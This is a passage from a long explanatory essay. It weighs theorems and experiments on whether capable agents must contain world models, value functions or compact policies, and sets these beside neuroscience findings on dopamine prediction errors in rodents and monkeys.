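This outcome can be bad for the group. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues show that their agents can treat their own choices as evidence about what similar agents will choose, which makes it rational for two copies to cooperate.

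AIQI shows that learned reward prediction can be enough for near-optimal behaviour, given unlimited computation and a grain of truth, but it can't show that reward prediction is necessary. Kim and Lee also mention Optimal Direct Policy Search, a 2011 method that tests each policy in a list of computable policies by running it repeatedly. It uses neither planning nor a world model, so it is an idealised case of a policy found by search. Its guarantee covers only tasks that restart after a limited time, and Kim and Lee leave a more general version to future work.

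### A world model recovered from behaviour

In *General agents contain world models*, Jonathan Richens and three colleagues at Google DeepMind assume only that an agent succeeds at many goals, and nothing about how it works. They were responding to an old dispute over whether intelligent behaviour requires an internal representation of the world. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks had proposed that it doesn't, and that the world is its own best model.

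Their environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which one it is in. The agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of moving between them never change. The goals are logical formulas that use the time words "now", "next" and "eventually". For example, "eventually reach room 12, and next be in the corridor" is a sequence of two sub-goals. A goal can also be a choice between sequences. The *depth* of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

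The theorem covers any deterministic agent that, for every goal up to depth n, succeeds with a probability of at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Let P be the probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. Anyone who can put goals to the agent and watch its choices can then estimate P with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a door that is open half the time (P = 0.5) and an agent with δ = 0.1, the numerator of the fraction is 0.5. At depth 51, the denominator is 50 × 0.9 = 45, so the error is at most √(0.5/45), or about 0.105. At depth 501, the denominator is 450, so the error is at most about 0.033.

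| Depth | Limit for P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 | Limit for P = 0.5, δ = 0.9 | Limit for P = 0.01, δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.021 |
| 501 | 0.033 | 0.100 | 0.007 |
| 5,001 | 0.011 | 0.032 | 0.002 |

With δ = 0.9, the agent may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, yet its choices still reveal P to within 0.1 at depth 501. But for a rare event, with a probability of 0.01, the limit on the error at depth 51 is about twice that probability, so an agent could do well without knowing whether the event ever happens.

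### The either-or goals in the proof

The proof offers the agent a choice between two goals that it can't both achieve, and uses its first action to find out which one it is pursuing. Suppose the fire door is open four times in five, independently on each visit. The robot must go through ten trials. In each one it goes to the junction, turns left, and either gets through or finds the door shut. The robot can satisfy the whole formula in either of two ways:

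- Turn left first, then get through the door *at most* k times in the ten trials.
- Turn right first, then get through the door *more than* k times.

The opening turn only commits the robot to one side of the bet and doesn't count as a trial. After that, nothing the robot does can change how often the door is open.

If k is 7, the chance of getting through at most seven times is about 32%, so a good agent turns right. If k is 8, the chance of getting through at most eight times is about 62%, so it turns left. The agent switches at 8, so the estimate of P is 8/10 = 0.8. An agent with δ = 0.6 is allowed more mistakes and could switch at 7, 8 or 9, which makes the estimate less precise. More trials make it more precise. Ten trials need a goal of depth 21, because each trial adds two sub-goals and the opening turn adds one.

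Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome recovers all the transition probabilities. The proof needs only a small family of goals for each probability, so an agent that does well on these simple goals has enough information, in principle, to plan for any other goal in that environment.

As Richens and colleagues acknowledge, the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses this information to plan, or prove anything deeper about what the agent knows. A gigantic table with the right first action for every formula would also satisfy the theorem's conditions. The theorem is still better evidence of a world model than Fox and Loewenstein had for value in REINFORCE, where the return came from outside the policy. Here, the finished policy must contain the information, because the questioner has no other source for it.

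### A test with 20 states

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action could lead to at most five states. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount, and then estimated the environment's probabilities from the agents' choices alone.

The average error fell from 0.171 for the least trained agents to 0.066 for the most trained with goals of depth up to 10, and from 0.155 to 0.031 with goals of depth up to 600. Every agent failed completely at some of the goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but good average performance was enough for the procedure to work in this environment.

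However, these agents were model-based. Each one estimated the transition probabilities from its training data and used those estimates to plan its answers. The recovery procedure had no access to the estimates, so the test shows that a hidden model can be recovered from an agent's behaviour, but not that an agent without an explicit model would acquire one. For the best-trained agents, increasing the depth from 50 to 600 reduced the error only from 0.034 to 0.031, probably because most of the remaining error was in the agents' own models.

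### Agents with one-step goals

The result does not hold for an agent whose goals all concern the next step. Suppose the robot's only kind of goal is to be in some set of places a minute from now. It has to know which action is most likely to succeed, but not how likely. If the left and right doors are always equally likely to be open, either turn is optimal, whether that likelihood is 0.1 or 0.9. Richens and colleagues use a case like this to prove that nobody can derive any bound on the transition probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if the agent is optimal.

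The heading for the main result, "No model-free path to general agents", is stronger than the proof. The theorem rules out a policy that handles many long goals well but carries no information about how the environment behaves. It allows a model-free method to produce a policy that implicitly holds the same information as a world model. Zhu notes that researchers use "world model" for things ranging from video generators to learned simulators, and some of the disagreement comes from this.

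Adapting to a changed environment requires more knowledge. Suppose a lamp above the fire door is lit whenever the door is open. A robot that pursues many goals in this building only has to know that the two go together. If an electrician disconnects the lamp, the robot also has to know that the lamp doesn't open the door. In earlier work, Richens and Tom Everitt proved that an agent that does well across enough changes of this kind must have learned a causal model.

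### Random choices and hidden states

The theorem assumes that the agent never randomises and always sees the true state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. If the agent randomises, the questioner looks for the point at which its preferred first action changes. This works only if δ is below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin for every either-or goal still gets at least half the best possible success rate, and the questioner learns nothing from its choices. The estimates are also less precise, with an error limit of about 0.046 instead of 0.033 when P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and the depth is 501.

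Cifuentes also finds a much simpler set of goals that works for deterministic agents. Each goal can be met by either of two sequences, such as "get through the door on the first trial" or "find it shut on all of the first s trials". If the door is open one time in five, the first sequence has a probability of 0.2, and the second has a probability of about 0.21 for seven trials and 0.17 for eight. An optimal agent therefore chooses the second sequence when s is seven and the first when s is eight, which shows that P is between about 0.188 and 0.203.

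The extension to hidden states is weaker than it appears. If the robot's camera is covered, so that every place looks the same, the theorem still holds, because the goals refer to where the robot really is and set no time limit. The robot can wander at random until it has happened to reach the junction and turn left as many times as the goal requires. It may never find out that it has achieved the goal. Its only intelligent decision is the first one, picking the likelier side of the bet, and for that it needs to know P.

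Cifuentes points out that the result could fail if success counted for less the longer it took. It does fail if the goals refer to what the agent observes. If every place in a building looks the same to a robot, the robot can be optimal for such goals without knowing anything about the building. Real agents see only part of their surroundings and usually have to be quick, so the case for a necessary world model is weaker for them than for agents that see everything and can take as long as they need.

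### Uneven competence

Real agents are also much better at some things than others. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that a suboptimal agent can't keep its failure rate under any fixed bound below 1 as goals become arbitrarily deep. Their proof covers only deterministic agents that act on the current state and the goal, without memory of earlier events. That is a severe restriction, since an agent often has to remember which sub-goals it has already achieved. The result doesn't contradict Richens and colleagues, who set a maximum goal depth.

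Lu and colleagues therefore look at one transition at a time. An agent that books things online may depend on a few critical steps, such as logging in, and know little about the rest of a website. If it does well on goals that test a particular transition, we can estimate that transition's probability from the agent's choices, even if it fails elsewhere. For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and 50 trials, their upper limit on the error is about 0.044, and more trials could not bring it below about 0.031.

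Their procedure takes the true probability as an input and checks whether the agent's choices are consistent with it. It is therefore useful for verifying an agent in a known environment but not for learning about an unknown one. A successful agent might therefore have a world model that is accurate only where its goals depend on it.

### Why AIQI is not a counterexample

Kim and Lee conclude that near-optimal behaviour doesn't require an explicit world model, while Richens and colleagues conclude that general agents must contain one. Both can be right, because Kim and Lee's agent, AIQI, pursues one fixed reward, whereas the agents Richens and colleagues study must do well when given different goals.

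Under a single reward, an action can have the same value in very different environments. Turning left is worth 6.2 if the fire door is open half the time, and about 6.2 if there is no door but a slow floor makes the trip take four and a half minutes. A robot rewarded only for deliveries can choose correctly without distinguishing these cases, but it would have to distinguish them if it might also need to reach the far side of the door within two minutes.

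In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) make the connection between values and world models precise. Consider a goal that gives a reward of 1 if the robot is beyond the door at the next step and 0 otherwise. The value of turning left for that goal is the probability that the robot gets through. Yamin and colleagues prove that if an agent's memory holds enough information to predict the values of enough such goals, it also holds enough to reconstruct approximately what each action does. Value predictions for a rich enough set of goals therefore amount to a world model, although predictions for a single goal can leave out most of the world.

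This theorem assumes that the memory supports those value predictions rather than deriving them from good performance, so it can't show that a general agent must predict value. A second theorem in the same paper starts from performance. Suppose the robot works in two buildings with identical junctions, has to turn left in one and right in the other, and isn't told which building it is in. To do well in both, it must usually have different memory states at the junction in each building. If it always reaches the junction after five minutes, a wrong turn there reduces the return by 1, and its overall loss is at most 0.1 with γ = 0.9, then the two distributions of memory states must differ by at least 0.66 on a scale where 1 means no overlap.

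The theorems could even apply to AIQI. Somebody could show it a new formula at the start of each task and reward it for satisfying the formula. AIQI would still have a single reward and no explicit world model. But if it learned to do well on all the either-or goals, its choices would reveal the transition probabilities, so its return predictor would have to contain information about the environment. Discounting complicates this, because AIQI would prefer goals it could achieve quickly.

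### The good regulator theorem

An older theorem, published by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby in 1970, seems to prove much the same thing with far less effort. Their paper is titled "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System." A regulator is anything that keeps a system under control, as a thermostat controls a room's temperature.

Richens and colleagues argue that the theorem proves only that, under several strong assumptions, an agent that makes its environment as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy. Conant and Ashby then interpret the policy as the model, with each action representing the states in which the agent takes it. By this standard, a robot that always turns right could count as a model of the building, because its policy is deterministic, although nobody could use it to predict anything. The newer theorem requires a model that predicts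 what each action will lead to, and it limits the model's error.

### Predicting the world without predicting reward

Reward doesn't appear in the theorem about many goals. Its agents receive each goal as a logical formula, as the planner in the parcel example received "parcel 7, is in, room 12", and they must contain information about the effects of actions. A planner with a correct description of those effects easily meets this requirement. Richens and colleagues write that the agent must have *learned* its model, but their proof also holds if a person wrote the model. The theorem therefore supports the symbolic tradition's emphasis on knowledge of the world at least as much as it supports learning from reward. It doesn't support premise 4 of the original argument, that nobody can write such knowledge by hand at the necessary breadth.

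A defender of reward prediction could turn each formula into a reward, with 1 for satisfying it and 0 for failing. The probability of success is then the expected reward, and anyone who has recovered the transition probabilities can calculate it for every goal. In this sense, an agent that meets the theorem's conditions has the information it would need to predict reward. But the agent only has to pick the more likely side of each bet, and the theorem allows it to do this by comparing two reward predictions, by planning, or by following a rule learned in training.

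## Whether a model, a policy or a value function is simplest to represent

According to premise 3 of the original argument, an agent must either compare predicted outcomes or apply a compact rule that covers many situations. The second option is available only if a compact rule exists. "Give way to anyone carrying a hot drink" is short, but the best rule for another task might be too large to store. Value functions and world models might also be compact for some tasks and too large to store for others.

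The *representation complexity* of a function is the size of the smallest circuit or network that computes it. It does not measure whether training would find that circuit or network.

### A puzzle with short rules

Suppose an office has 100 switches and a list of conditions, each naming three switches, such as "switch 4 is on, switch 9 is off, or switch 31 is on". The robot can decline the job at the start and receive a reward of 0.5. Otherwise it sets each switch in turn and receives 1 if every condition holds at the end, or 0 if not.

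The rules fit in a few lines, and checking a finished setting takes one pass through the list. But the best first move depends on whether any of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible settings satisfies the whole list. Deciding this is the 3-SAT problem, which Feng and Zhong (2023) turned into a task of this kind in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*. 3-SAT is NP-complete, so a fast method for every list would also give fast methods for a huge family of other problems. Nobody has found such a method. The model is therefore simple, while the best policy and the value function are both hard to compute.

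The list is part of what the robot observes, so its policy has to handle every possible list, much as a general agent has to handle new tasks. A simple policy can still perform modestly well, since a robot that always declines gets at least half the best possible score.

### Size and depth

A circuit computes with three kinds of gate. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its input. The circuit's *size* is the number of gates, and its *depth* is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Gates at the same level can work at the same time, so depth measures how many steps must happen in sequence. Depth is similar to the number of layers in a neural network.

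Suppose a circuit must determine whether an odd number of 100 lamps are lit. A circuit with one level of AND gates feeding an OR gate needs a separate AND gate for every odd arrangement, which makes 2⁹⁹ AND gates, or about 6 × 10²⁹. A deeper circuit can compare the lamps in pairs, then compare the results in pairs, using 99 small comparisons in seven rounds. Each doubling of the number of lamps adds a round. In 1984, Furst, Saxe and Sipser proved that if the depth stays fixed, the circuit's size must grow faster than any fixed power of the number of lamps. Most of the results below are about fixed depth, so "hard" often means hard to compute in a few steps.

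### Simple dynamics with an enormous policy

Dong, Luo and Ma (2020), in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built an environment whose state is a single number between 0 and 1. They measured a function's complexity by the number of straight pieces in its graph. A network with one hidden layer of d units can produce at most d + 1 pieces.

The state is a binary fraction. At each step, the first digit after the point is removed and the others move one place left. The reward is 1 if the removed digit was 1, and 0 otherwise. The agent can either do nothing or give up a small amount of reward to add 1 at the Hth place of the new number. H is 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps over which future rewards still matter. With H = 4, the state 0.10110 becomes 0.0110 if the agent does nothing and 0.0111 if it adds the 1. Three steps later, the added 1 reaches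 the first place and earns a reward.

The best policy is to accept the penalty whenever digit H + 1 is 0. For each action, the graph of the dynamics has at most three pieces, but the policy's graph has 2^(H+1), because the best action changes whenever that digit does. The policy has 32 pieces for H = 4 and about 2.5 × 10³⁰ for H = 100, which corresponds to the common discount factor of 0.99. The value function is a fractal, with detail at every scale. Even a policy that earns only 92% of the best return needs a number of pieces that grows exponentially with H.

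However, "check digit H + 1" is a very short rule. An agent that received the digits separately would need to read only one. The difficulty is in using a network of fixed depth to extract that digit from a single number. Dong and colleagues note that a network with H layers could represent the value function, but they found such networks hard to train even in a toy environment.

They also checked whether the gap appears in less carefully designed environments. Of 1,000 randomly generated environments with at most four pieces in the dynamics and a horizon of ten steps, 8.6% had best policies with more than 100 pieces. When they designed the random dynamics to fluctuate more, 68.7% had best policies with more than 1,000 pieces.

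### Values that require counting

*On Representation Complexity of Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2023) replaces the count of pieces with circuit size, which applies to any function a computer can store. In the paper's first example, each move flips two lamps, and the agent earns a reward at every step on which all the lamps are off. Small circuits of fixed depth can compute the effect of a move and the reward. But the agent can earn a reward only if it starts with an even number of lit lamps, and such circuits cannot compute the value function because they cannot distinguish even from odd.

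Playing the game well is much easier than computing its value. The agent only has to turn off any two lit lamps. If the number of lit lamps is odd, this policy will fail, but so would every other policy.

Their main result covers a broader class. In a simplified version, the robot passes n switches in order and can flip each one or move on. After the last switch, it earns 1 for every remaining step if the switches match a target pattern. If m switches are wrong at the start, the value is n + 1 − m, because each correction uses up a step. The robot must count the errors in the whole row to compute this value, but it can act well by looking only at the switch in front of it. When flips work only under a randomly chosen condition, the value function is still harder to represent than the model in nearly all cases.

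Feng and Zhong object that this gap disappears for neural networks. Each unit adds up its inputs, so even a shallow network can count errors easily.

### A policy that works without knowing the score

Feng and Zhong therefore looked for a value function that would also be hard for networks, and found one by making a circuit the board of a game. Here is a small example with five nodes:

| Node | How to compute it | Correct value |
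|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Always 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Node 1 AND node 2 | 0 |
| 4 | NOT node 3 | 1 |
| 5 | Node 4 AND node 1 | 1 |

The game works like this:

1. The agent sees the first two columns and a blank worksheet.
2. On each turn, it picks a node. If the worksheet already has the inputs for that node, the node's value appears on it. Otherwise nothing changes.
3. The agent has enough turns to fill in every node. It earns 1 if the last node's value is 1, and 0 otherwise.

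The model is simple because each move involves one node and at most two inputs. The best policy is also simple. It picks the lowest-numbered blank node whose inputs are on the worksheet, and a shallow circuit can do this by checking all the nodes at once and selecting the first that qualifies.

To predict the return from the start, however, the agent has to work out whether the last node will be 1 or 0. Each node may depend on the one before, so in a circuit of a thousand nodes this can take a thousand consecutive steps. The policy doesn't require this calculation because the same moves are optimal in either case.

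This value function is P-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's size. Feng and Zhong prove that networks with a fixed number of layers and a reasonable width cannot represent it, assuming, as is widely believed, that such networks cannot solve every problem solvable in that many steps. The proof also covers transformers, the networks behind language models, when they answer in a single pass.

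Part of the order holds more generally. If a small circuit can compute the value of every action and there are not too many actions, a slightly larger circuit can compare the values and output the best action. So if the value function is simple to represent, the best policy is too, but the reverse doesn't always hold. No such guarantee exists for the model.

### Tests on simulated bodies

Both teams then trained agents to control simulated bodies, and measured how well small networks could reproduce each function on data from those agents.

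| | Zhu and colleagues | Feng and Zhong |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper, InvertedPendulum, Walker2d | Ant, HalfCheetah, Humanoid, InvertedPendulum |
| Small networks | 1–3 hidden layers of 16–128 units | 2–3 layers of 16 or 32 units |
| Runs for each setting | 5 | 5 |
| Smallest errors | Dynamics and reward | Dynamics and reward |
| Middle | Policy not tested | Policy |
| Largest errors | Value function | Value function |

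Feng and Zhong found the same order in every task, with datasets of 30,000, 100,000 and 300,000 examples. But the comparison may favour the model. A simulated body usually moves only a little in one step, so a network that copied the present state might already predict the next one fairly well. Also, the policy and the value function came from networks with three layers of 256 units, so networks of that size can represent them. The errors show only that much smaller networks fit some functions less well than others.

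Dong and colleagues looked for a realistic task in which even a large network would be too small. They tried a humanoid with different goals, a robotic hand turning a cube, and a robot arm that reaches, pushes and places objects. In every case, a sufficiently large network trained for long enough matched the best known performance. Nobody knows the best possible performance on these tasks, so the networks could still fall short of it, but there is no sign that they do. Dong and colleagues suggest that the magnitude of a network's weights may be a more informative measure than the number of its units.

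### Where the order changes

A policy or value function can be simpler to represent than a model. In Feng and Zhong's extreme example, the environment has complicated dynamics but no rewards, so the value is always 0 and every policy is optimal. A delivery robot with a camera is closer to this case than the puzzles are, because a full model of its observations would have to predict clothes and shadows. Its model is simple only if it can leave out such details, as MuZero's does. A theorem by Richens and colleagues implies that a robot with many goals can leave out less.

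Results from 2026 conflict on whether a policy or a value function is simpler to represent. *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (2026) supports Feng and Zhong's order, in which the policy is simpler. Under certain regularity conditions, the number of actions limits the complexity of the best policy, while the value function can become more complex as the number of situations grows. With two actions, for example, the whole policy might be one boundary between "left" and "right".

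Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, find the opposite order for agents that learn from an expert, whose value function can be simpler to represent than its policy. Suppose two corridors are equally fast, and an experienced robot chooses between them by the pattern of the carpet. Copying its policy requires representing carpet patterns, but its value function assigns both corridors the same value. Viano et al. prove that, in one family of tasks, any set of policies that includes every possible expert must be exponentially large, while a two-dimensional family of value functions covers them all.

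They tested the idea on four standard control tasks, using an expert network with two hidden layers of 64 units. Learners of the same size did well by copying the expert's actions, but smaller ones did worse. A method that used value functions instead still did well with only two units per layer. This is compatible with Feng and Zhong's general result, which guarantees only that some best policy is easy to represent, since the expert may follow a different policy.

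The advantage holds only if the learner can ask what the expert would do in situations the learner itself reaches. Viano and colleagues prove that a simple value function is not enough for efficient learning from recordings alone. They also prove that knowing the exact reward function is not enough, even if the learner can ask questions. Immediate reward identifies good situations but not the actions that lead to them.

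### Computing an answer instead of storing it

When the rules are simple and good action is complex, an agent can store the rules and work out its action when it needs one. Dong and colleagues calculate the exchange rate for their binary environment. If the agent looks k steps ahead and then consults a stored value function, that function needs only 2^(H−k+1) pieces, but trying every sequence of actions multiplies the running time by 2^k. For H = 10:

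| Steps of look-ahead | Stored pieces | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,048 | 1 |
| 3 | 256 | 8 |
| 5 | 64 | 32 |
| 10 | 2 | 1,024 |

Partial look-ahead helped in one random environment, where the best policy had 765 pieces and the value function had about 40,000. A model-free learner with 16,384 hidden units did not get close to the best return after a million runs, but adding three steps of look-ahead with a learned model brought it close. On the simulated bodies, four steps improved the results for Ant and Humanoid but made little difference on simpler tasks. In the realistic tasks, look-ahead made learning faster but gave no gain once training had converged.

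AlphaGo Zero's search makes a similar exchange. This can help partly because a stored policy must cover every situation, whereas search only has to handle the current one.

Computation other than look-ahead can also be useful. A robot can decide whether a row of lamps has an odd number lit by walking along it and flipping a single bit of memory at each lit lamp. A small program that runs for many steps can thus replace a huge shallow circuit. Shan and colleagues found that their reasoning critics improved reliably with size but their one-pass critics did not, and they use Feng and Zhong's theory to explain the difference. When each had to pick the best of eight possible continuations of a solution, the reasoning critic succeeded 33% of the time and the one-pass critic 20%.

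Extra computation did not replace learning in that experiment. GPT-5 could also reason about a solution, but it had not been trained on the results of the model it was judging. Its average squared error was 0.129, compared with 0.051 for the trained critic. A good mathematician might likewise misjudge a student's chances without knowing the student.

The last row of the table is the most relevant to the claim about general intelligence. With ten steps of look-ahead, the agent needs almost no stored value function and no stored policy, only the rules and the reward. The agent therefore does not need a compact policy or learned value function in that environment if it has time to compute. But the running time doubles with each extra step, and at H = 100 the agent would have to compare about 10³⁰ sequences. An agent that cannot make that many comparisons needs a shortcut, which could be a learned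 policy or value function, or a calculation that uses the problem's structure, such as reading digit H + 1.

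## What animal brains appear to learn

Animals act flexibly without having time to compare 10³⁰ sequences of actions, and neuroscientists have long asked which shortcuts their brains learn. Since the 1990s, the leading answer has been that they learn to predict reward. This answer is based on the behavior of certain midbrain cells that release dopamine, a chemical that affects how connections between neurons change. More recent experiments suggest that brains also learn policies directly, as well as some predictions unrelated to reward.

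### Dopamine and reward prediction errors

In the 1960s, the psychologist Leon Kamin found that rats learn little about a new cue if an older one already predicts the outcome. If a light reliably precedes food and the experimenter then adds a tone, the rat barely connects the tone with food. This effect, called blocking, suggests that animals learn from errors in their predictions and not simply from events occurring together.

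In 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague linked this idea to dopamine. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) describes the basic task, in which an animal received juice for pressing a lever when a small light came on. Suppose the juice is worth 1 and later rewards count in full. Temporal-difference learning, which corrects each prediction using the next one, then implies these errors:

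| | When the light comes on | When the juice is due |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 0 | +1 |
| After learning, juice arrives | +1 | 0 |
| After learning, no juice | +1 | −1 |

The prediction error moves to the light because the animal cannot tell when the light will come on, so the light is an unexpected sign that juice is coming. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) reports that 55–80% of the dopamine neurons Schultz and his colleagues recorded in macaque monkeys fired more for unexpected juice or for a cue that predicted it, did not react to fully expected juice, and fired less when expected juice failed to come. If these neurons signalled pleasure, they would have responded to the juice even when it was fully expected.

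Later experiments supported a causal role for dopamine in learning. Steinberg and colleagues used light to activate genetically modified dopamine neurons in rats, a technique called optogenetics, during a blocking experiment. The rats then learned about the new cue they would otherwise have ignored. Other researchers found that briefly silencing dopamine neurons had the same effect as a disappointing outcome.

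Dopamine activity does not match temporal-difference learning exactly. In 2013, researchers found that dopamine rises steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, although the standard theory predicts no error in that case. The theory can account for this rise if value increases more and more steeply near the goal. Dopamine neurons that project to different parts of the brain also behave differently from one another, and many show nothing like a reward prediction error.

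Even if the match were perfect, we still would not know what the error trains. The error could improve stored values for each action, which the animal compares when it chooses, or adjust a policy directly, as a critic's errors do in PPO.

### Choosing without comparing values

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, doubt that brains routinely choose by comparing values. Suppose four actions bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. An animal that stores values would learn those four numbers. A policy trained with a critic might instead learn weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0, because it only has to settle on one of the two best actions. These weights don't show that the second action is better than the first.

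They cite a 2015 experiment in which people learned about two pairs of options. Both options in one pair sometimes brought rewards, and both in the other sometimes brought punishments. When people later had to choose between the less rewarding option and the less punishing one, they tended to pick the one that brought punishments. A policy learner could make this mistake because training had strengthened its tendency to choose that option over the other in its pair. A value learner that measured each outcome against the average for its pair could make the same mistake, so the result rules out only value learners that use a single absolute scale.

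The orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes, has many neurons whose activity rises or falls with the value of the options on offer. In one early study, neurons responded weakly to an option when it appeared with a better one and strongly when it appeared with a worse one. This looks more like a preference than a fixed value. Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test of whether neurons respond to two simultaneous offers of 0.1 ml of juice as they do to a single offer of 0.2 ml. They knew of nobody who had tried it. In contrast, *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices* reports that the values encoded there help determine what an animal chooses.

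Their argument is narrower than the paper's title suggests. They use "value" to mean the worth of a single item on a scale common to all goods, and explicitly distinguish this from the expected sum of future rewards. The critic in their example learns to predict that sum, so an animal could fit their account and still depend on learned reward prediction.

In *Value-free reinforcement learning*, Bennett, Niv and Langdon (2021) review behavioural and neural findings that they think policy-gradient models such as REINFORCE explain more simply than value-based models do. Their view prompted Fox and Loewenstein to reply that policy learners still need value in order to learn.

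### A policy model of thirsty mice

Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023), in *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, tested such a model on nine thirsty mice. Each mouse heard a half-second tone, and one second after the tone ended, a drop of sweetened water arrived regardless of what the mouse did. Over 800 trials, the mice learned to collect the water sooner, partly by starting to lick before it came.

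The researchers fitted two models with equal numbers of adjustable parameters to this early licking. One learned to predict reward by temporal-difference learning. The other was a policy model, a version of REINFORCE that changed its tendency to lick according to how quickly the mouse had reached the water. The policy model fitted better, by an average of about 253 in log likelihood. With roughly 1,000 trials per mouse, it gave the observed licking about 1.3 times the probability that the reward-prediction model did on a typical trial.

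Coddington and colleagues also propose a different role for dopamine. Most researchers identify dopamine with the temporal-difference error, which determines whether a prediction goes up or down. Coddington and colleagues think dopamine acts more like the learning rate α, which determines only how large the change is. One reason is that the mice with the largest dopamine responses to water in the first 100 trials were the slowest to collect it at the end of training.

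Their main test relied on whether the mouse was already licking when the water arrived. A mouse that is already licking can hardly do better than usual, so any deviation tends to be for the worse, while a mouse that isn't licking can easily do better. If dopamine signals success, extra dopamine on trials with early licking should encourage licking. If it only amplifies what the mouse learns from the trial, extra dopamine should discourage licking when given on those trials and encourage it when given on the others.

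The second prediction was right. Five mice that received extra dopamine after early licking came to lick less before the water arrived than unstimulated mice did, and six that received it on the other trials came to lick more. The stimulation lasted 0.15 seconds and roughly doubled the natural dopamine response to water. Four other mice received a stronger, half-second stimulation on trials with early licking, and they licked more, as the standard theory predicts. Some earlier evidence for that theory may therefore reflect unnaturally large doses of dopamine.

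The comparison of models is less decisive than the stimulation experiment. It covers one task and one model from each family, and one model learned from the reward while the other learned from the time taken to collect it. The policy model also compared each trial with a running average of recent trials, which is a crude prediction of performance, although the researchers report consistent results without the average.

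### Errors about actions and neutral cues

*Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues, 2025) describes a dopamine signal in mice that tracks actions rather than reward. The mice heard a burst of tones and had to go to one side if most were low and the other if most were high. In the ventral striatum, a region beneath the front of the brain, dopamine followed the usual pattern of reward prediction errors. In the tail of the striatum, further back, dopamine rose when a mouse moved towards the side opposite the recording site and hardly responded to the outcome.

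Greenstreet and colleagues call this movement signal an *action prediction error*. It was largest when the action was hard to predict from the sound. For example, going left after a low tone is more surprising if a mouse does so half the time than if it does so nine times in ten. The signal shrank as the mice learned the task, and it was smaller if a mouse had made the same choice the last time it heard that sound. It grew again when white noise replaced a familiar sound. Larger or smaller rewards than usual did not change it significantly.

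The signal also affects learning. Mice that had lost the dopamine neurons supplying the tail learned more slowly and reached lower accuracy. Artificial dopamine release in the tail, paired with a sound and the movement that followed, made mice more likely to repeat that movement. The same treatment in the ventral striatum had no significant effect.

An animal that learned only from action prediction errors would strengthen whatever it already did, mistakes as readily as successes. In the study's simulations, this kind of learning could not find rewarding actions on its own. It worked when a system based on reward prediction errors first steered the animal towards good choices, and repetition then made those choices stable. The study is evidence that mice have a value-free way of storing a policy, but that they need information about reward to acquire a useful one.

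Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, removed reward from the first stage of learning. They presented 14 rats with neutral cues in fixed pairs, so that A always came before B, and C before D. At first, dopamine rose at every cue. The responses then faded, faster and further for B and D, which the rats could predict, than for A and C, which they could not.

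Growing familiarity cannot explain this difference. In another five rats, the researchers reversed the order without warning, and the response to B and D returned as soon as those cues came first. In six more rats, they swapped the partners, so that A came before D and C before B, and the response to the second cue also returned. Dopamine in these experiments tracked errors in predicting which cue would come next, even though no cue had ever predicted food.

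The rats could also use what they had learned. After the researchers paired B with food, rats with a working orbitofrontal cortex searched for food more during A than during C, although neither had ever preceded food. They had apparently combined "A leads to B", which they had learned without reward, with "B leads to food" in a small world model. When a drug suppressed the orbitofrontal cortex, the rats still responded to B but no longer distinguished A from C.

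### Values that follow dopamine stimulation

*VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations* (Pan-Vazquez, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2025) provides the best recent evidence for the older view. Eight mice turned a wheel left or right. One direction led to a reward 70% of the time and the other 10%, and the better direction changed without warning. The reward was one second of artificial stimulation of the mouse's dopamine neurons, signaled by a sound.

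While the mice worked, the researchers recorded 5,109 neurons in the striatum. About 20% of them tracked the value of turning left or right, as estimated from the mouse's recent choices and rewards. Dopamine activity was therefore enough, without food or drink, to produce signals that look like learned values. These signals were most common in the middle of the caudoputamen, the upper part of the striatum (27% of neurons), and least common in the nucleus accumbens (14%), even though the stimulated neurons mainly send their dopamine there. The mice were also working for the sound that announced the stimulation rather than for the stimulation itself. Pan-Vazquez and colleagues conclude that dopamine makes cues valuable, and that these cues help the brain learn the values of actions.

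The length of the bursts is a reason for caution. Natural bursts in response to reward last at most about 0.2 seconds. Coddington and colleagues found that half a second of strong stimulation produced value-like learning, but brief stimulation matched in size to the natural response did not.

### Tasks that cannot separate the theories

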